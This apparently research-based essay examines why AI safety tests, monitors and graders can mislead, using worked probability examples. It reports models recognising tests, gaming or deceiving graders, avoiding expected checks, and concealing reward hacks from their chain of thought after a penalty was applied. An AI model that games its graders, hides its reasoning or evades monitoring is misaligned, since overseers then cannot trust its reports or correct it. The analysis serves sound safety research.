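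A low score on a test of ability is less informative than a high one, because a model can fail on purpose. On a test of conduct, a good result is less informative than a bad one, because a model that can predict what the testers want to see can often do it. Suppose 1,000 models take a safety test, and 100 of them would misbehave in ordinary use. All 900 good models pass. If the bad models don't recognize the test and only 5% of them pass, then 5 of the 905 models that pass are bad, or about 0.6%. If most of the bad models recognize the test and 90% of the bad models pass, then 90 of the 990 that pass are bad, or about 9.1%. The share was 10% before the test, so in that case passing is almost no evidence of good conduct.

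Bad conduct in a test is harder to dismiss than good conduct. Even if a model misbehaves because it has worked out that the test isn't real, the result shows that it can misbehave and will in at least some circumstances. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The first finding is reassuring only to the extent that the model took the temptation to be real, while the second doesn't depend on this.

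### Monitoring in ordinary use

A monitor observes what the model does for real users, so its findings don't have to carry over from an artificial setting. The main uncertainty is what the monitor misses. A model that can predict what the monitor overlooks could misbehave without setting off an alarm, so a lack of alarms doesn't show that nothing went wrong. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol took steps to avoid checks it expected, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

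An alarm stays informative when a reliable record backs it. For example, if a log that the model can't edit records that the model deleted a file, that is good evidence of the deletion whatever the model believes about the monitor. Developers can also have reviewers examine a random sample of the sessions that raised no alarm. If the reviewers examine 3,000 and find no misbehavior, developers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such sessions contain misbehavior the reviewers would recognize. This estimate doesn't cover misbehavior that both the monitor and the reviewers would miss.

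The same kind of review is useful for tests, because a transcript can show that a model reached the right answer by the wrong method, which the score alone can't. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lists transcript review first in its advice on detecting cheating.

### Training until the tests pass

Developers can weaken a test even if the model knows nothing about it. They usually test many checkpoints, adjust the training when they find a problem, and release a model once the results are good enough, so the released model is certain to have passed.

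In the example with 1,000 models, suppose that no model recognizes the test. Developers adjust each bad model that fails and test it again, but the adjustments never reach the underlying problem, and each one just gives the model another 5% chance of passing. The chance that a bad model passes at least once in ten attempts is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx0.40$$

About 40 bad models now pass alongside the 900 good ones, so about 4.3% of passing models are bad, compared with 0.6% when each model had one attempt. A bad model can start passing by getting better at recognizing tests, so this process could favor models that recognize tests even if no one intends it to.

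The example assumes that the adjustments never work, which is too pessimistic. If developers find and remove the cause of a problem, a pass after the repair is good news. But the original test can't distinguish a repair from a patch that covers only the tested cases. Developers can get better evidence from a test that looks quite different and had no influence on the adjustments. That test provides its best evidence only once, because if the model fails and developers change it in response, the test becomes part of the process that selected the final model.

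### A second grader kept out of training

Developers can apply the same idea to the grader by scoring a sample of outputs with a second grader that never influences training. If training exploits a bias that only the first grader has, the first grader's scores will rise faster than the second's.

Suppose that during training the first grader's average score rises by 2.5 points and the second grader's rises by 1 point. The rise in the first grader's score can come from better quality, a bias that both graders share, or a bias that only the first grader has. In the table, the second grader has no bias of its own.

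| Change in quality | Change from shared bias | Change from first grader's own bias | First grader's score | Second grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +1 |
| 0 | +1 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +1 |
| −2 | +3 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +1 |

The 1.5-point gap correctly measures the first grader's own bias in every row. But each grader's score is also the same in every row, whether quality rose by a point, stayed the same or fell by two. The gap can't distinguish these cases because subtracting one score from the other cancels the bias they share. A growing gap is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a stable one is only weak evidence that there is none.

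In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a second judge exposed reward hacking in some models but missed it in the Llama model that had learned to mislead judges. A third judge missed it too, so adding more judges of the same kind evidently isn't enough to catch reward hacking in every model.

A second grader is most useful if it has information that the first one lacks. Another judge without the city report would probably also give the bus summary an 8, so the gap between the two scores would be zero. A judge with the report would fail the summary on at least the criterion about errors and give it 6 or less, but it would have to read forty pages for every summary it scores. Developers can limit the reading by checking only a sample, but small samples make small gaps hard to detect. If the difference between the two graders' scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, a sample of 100 summaries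 gives the average gap a standard error of 0.2 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 1.5 points but not one of 0.2.

The second grader also stops being independent if developers use it to choose between checkpoints. Although the model never trains on that grader's scores, the developers are selecting for high ones.

### Randomized and renewed tests

Developers who know exactly which tasks a test contains have an incentive to train for those tasks and neglect others. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer chooses a model, and the evaluator then runs the test. Neither side necessarily knows all the tasks that matter to society.

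Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome when the evaluator doesn't know every task that matters, because the developer gains nothing from improving on anything outside the set. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private set, the developer does best by training for everything it thinks the test might include. The loss to society is at most

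$$4B\times\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi)$$

where $B$ is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to performance on any task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test, $\tilde\pi$, differ from the real importance of each task, $\mu$. The distance is zero if the developer expects the test to cover each task in proportion to its importance. Secrecy can therefore encourage a developer to work on tasks that the evaluator has never heard of, as long as the developer thinks they might come up.

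The evaluator gives away some of this advantage each time it runs the test. If there are $N$ tasks in total and the evaluator reveals $k$ of them in each of $t$ rounds, the upper bound on the loss grows in proportion to

$$\frac{kt}{kt+N}$$

With 400 tasks and 50 rounds, this fraction is 0.11 if the evaluator reveals one task per round and 0.50 if it reveals eight. But a score based on one task is very noisy, and using eight would cut its standard deviation by almost two-thirds. An evaluator who wants both stable scores and secrecy has to keep finding neglected tasks and adding them.

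Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation. They used 48 models' results on MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions, to estimate which of eight skills each question required. Their simulated evaluator initially knew only questions that relied on four of the skills. When it never corrected this gap, the developer's specialization got worse from round to round, and did so faster when the evaluator revealed more questions. When the evaluator kept correcting the gap, specialization peaked and then declined. The developers were simulated too, so the experiment shows that the theory works on realistic data about skills, but doesn't show that real companies would respond this way.

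Renewing tests is also slow. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. They acknowledge that private tests are harder for outsiders to audit.

Their analysis concerns developers who train for a test, and randomization offers less protection against a model that predicts its grader. It hides which task will come next, but once the model receives the task, it can still recognize a test and reason about what the grader rewards. If every task uses the same judge, that judge's bias also stays the same across rounds. An evaluator could pick the judge at random too. If only one judge in four gave two extra points for an invented figure, that bonus would be worth 0.5 points on average, and penalties from the other three judges might outweigh it. Picking judges at random wouldn't help with a bias that all four shared.

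### Correcting scores for a judge's bias

Instead of replacing a biased judge, researchers can estimate its bias and allow for it. In Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, the UK AI Security Institute sets out a statistical method for this. A person and a model judge score the same answers, and the researchers fit a model in which each answer has an underlying value $\phi$ on a continuous scale:

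$$\phi=\beta_0+\beta_1X$$

Here $X$ is 1 for the judge and −1 for the person, so the judge differs from the person by $2\beta_1$. Estimated thresholds divide the continuous scale into scores from 1 to 10. The method gives a range of plausible values for the difference, which helps researchers avoid correcting for a difference that may only be noise.

Researchers can also add a term for length to the equation to check whether the judge favors long answers, and a term that combines the judge's identity with the author's to check whether it favors its own answers. Dubois and colleagues' method can also include several models in the same analysis, so researchers can compare the models while checking the judge. They demonstrate the method on simulated data, which shows that it can recover a known bias but not how well it works on real judges.

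The correction can only cover features that researchers have recorded. Suppose a judge gives two extra points to summaries with invented figures, and 5% of summaries contain one. Its scores are too high by 0.1 points on average, which researchers might reasonably ignore. If further training raises the share of such summaries to 60%, the average error becomes 1.2 points, and subtracting the old estimate of 0.1 still leaves an error of 1.1. To correct the rest, researchers would have to label the invented figures separately or keep collecting new human scores as the model changes.

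The human scores also have to be right. A person who grades the summary without reading the report may give it the same 8 as the judge, and the estimated bias will then be zero even if the judge is biased. The same problem arises with a second grader that shares the judge's bias.

### Rewarding the model for admitting faults

A model often has better information than its grader about what it did, so developers might ask it. But the model may give whatever answer earns the best score. OpenAI's work on "confessions" (2025) tried to avoid this by having the model answer first and then write a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. A judge rewards the report only for honesty, and admitting a fault does not change the reward for the original answer. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 this way and found that it often admitted to faults that its original answer had concealed, and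 that the training made its reports modestly more honest.

Separate rewards remove the penalty for honesty, but the confession judge is still a grader, and a model might predict its mistakes too. Suppose a model has broken a rule, and its report earns 1 if the judge considers it honest and 0 otherwise. If the judge catches false denials with probability $c$ and wrongly rejects true admissions with probability $d$, the expected rewards are

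$$\text{admission: }1-d\qquad\text{denial: }1-c$$

Admitting the fault is therefore the better strategy whenever $c$ is greater than $d$. The judge doesn't have to be good at catching lies, as long as it rarely rejects an admission. This is much easier than finding every fault unaided, which is the best argument for the method.

In the bus example, a judge without the report has no direct way to catch a false denial. If the judge also believes every admission, both probabilities are zero, and training gives the model no incentive to tell the truth. The model might still admit to inventing the figure if it has learned on other tasks that honest reports score higher. A model that believes the figure has nothing to admit, so confessions can't correct its mistakes. Training could also teach a model to admit to many trivial faults because the judge rewards such admissions, much as Claude Mythos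 5 learned to flag minor decisions as judgment calls.

### Why penalizing written reasoning can backfire

Penalizing a model for planning a shortcut in its chain of thought gives it an incentive to leave the shortcut out of its reasoning, because the penalty depends on what the model writes. Suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.4, a shortcut earns 1, and mentioning the shortcut subtracts 0.8. The shortcut then earns 0.2 if the model mentions it, which is less than an honest attempt earns, but still earns 1 if the model doesn't. Without the penalty, the shortcut would earn 1 either way, so the model would have no incentive to hide it.

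A penalty could still reduce shortcuts that are too complicated to carry out without writing down the steps. It could also work if the model found it hard to control what it writes. OpenAI treats chain-of-thought monitoring as one of several layers of defense, and finds it reassuring that models have limited control over their reasoning. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Gemini models have more of this control than OpenAI's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had more than any other current model.

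Google has published a clear example of the penalty backfiring. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. But features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

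If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model's references to hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This is only one comparison, but Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

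OpenAI also discovered that some graders could read models' reasoning during training, and concluded that this probably did little harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores graders gave, and OpenAI's measure of how well monitors can use the reasoning stayed fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and again found no effect on that measure. It didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes.

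The two companies' findings are compatible. Google aimed its penalty at shortcuts, so training directly discouraged the model from mentioning them. OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning, but it may have had little effect on their scores. Google also measured a common behavior, while OpenAI's evidence could miss changes in a rare one. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that mentions misaligned goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes and gets a lower score each time. This would be about 15 episodes in every million, too few to change the overall measurements. But the training run might still be large enough for the model to learn to leave such goals out of its reasoning.

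Redwood Research estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused, and it puts the chance that the training suppressed signs of misalignment at perhaps 3%. These numbers are the judgment of one reviewer, who relied partly on OpenAI's statements about evidence it hadn't published. OpenAI also ran other experiments in which it put pressure on the reasoning, nearly all with more affected samples than any of the released models had. The properties it measured didn't change substantially, but others might change more quickly.

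Such accidents are hard for outsiders to detect. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an earlier post from Redwood Research, praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI found its own cases only after it built a system to scan past training runs for them. At Anthropic, graders could see the reasoning of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

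Keeping graders away from the reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will stay informative. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models on programming tasks with known loopholes and asked them not to use the loopholes. Two models learned to use them anyway. The reasoning matched the actions in one model but not in the other, which was trained with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. That penalty may have kept the reasoning looking like the original model's while the actions changed. The comparison involved only two runs, so the cause is uncertain. Redwood Research adds that training on final answers can also change how a model reasons, and that models trained on the outputs of earlier ones may pick up uninformative reasoning from them. It thinks these effects could matter more than OpenAI's accident did.

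### When predicting the grader is harmless

Predicting a grader is probably often useful. If the grader is right, the answer with the highest predicted score is also the best answer. A writer who anticipates an editor's objections may fix real faults, and a model that could not predict at all how people would judge its work would be worse at filling gaps in its instructions.

Even a moderately biased grader can be worth predicting. In the earlier example with normally distributed quality and bias, a model that chose the draft with the highest predicted score still got about 89% of the possible gain in quality. Training a model to ignore its graders could therefore reduce quality for users more than the bias does.

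This argument is strongest for tasks with reliable checks and weakest for tasks where the grader lacks information that the model has. It also assumes that developers can tell which kind of task they have. They can't tell from high scores, because a good answer and a successful exploit may score the same. They have to examine the grader separately, for instance by giving it answers with known faults and counting how many it accepts.

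It may be easier to improve the grader than to stop the model from predicting its scores. If the grader checked the figures in the bus summary against the city report, a model that predicted its score accurately would have a reason to leave out the invented figure.
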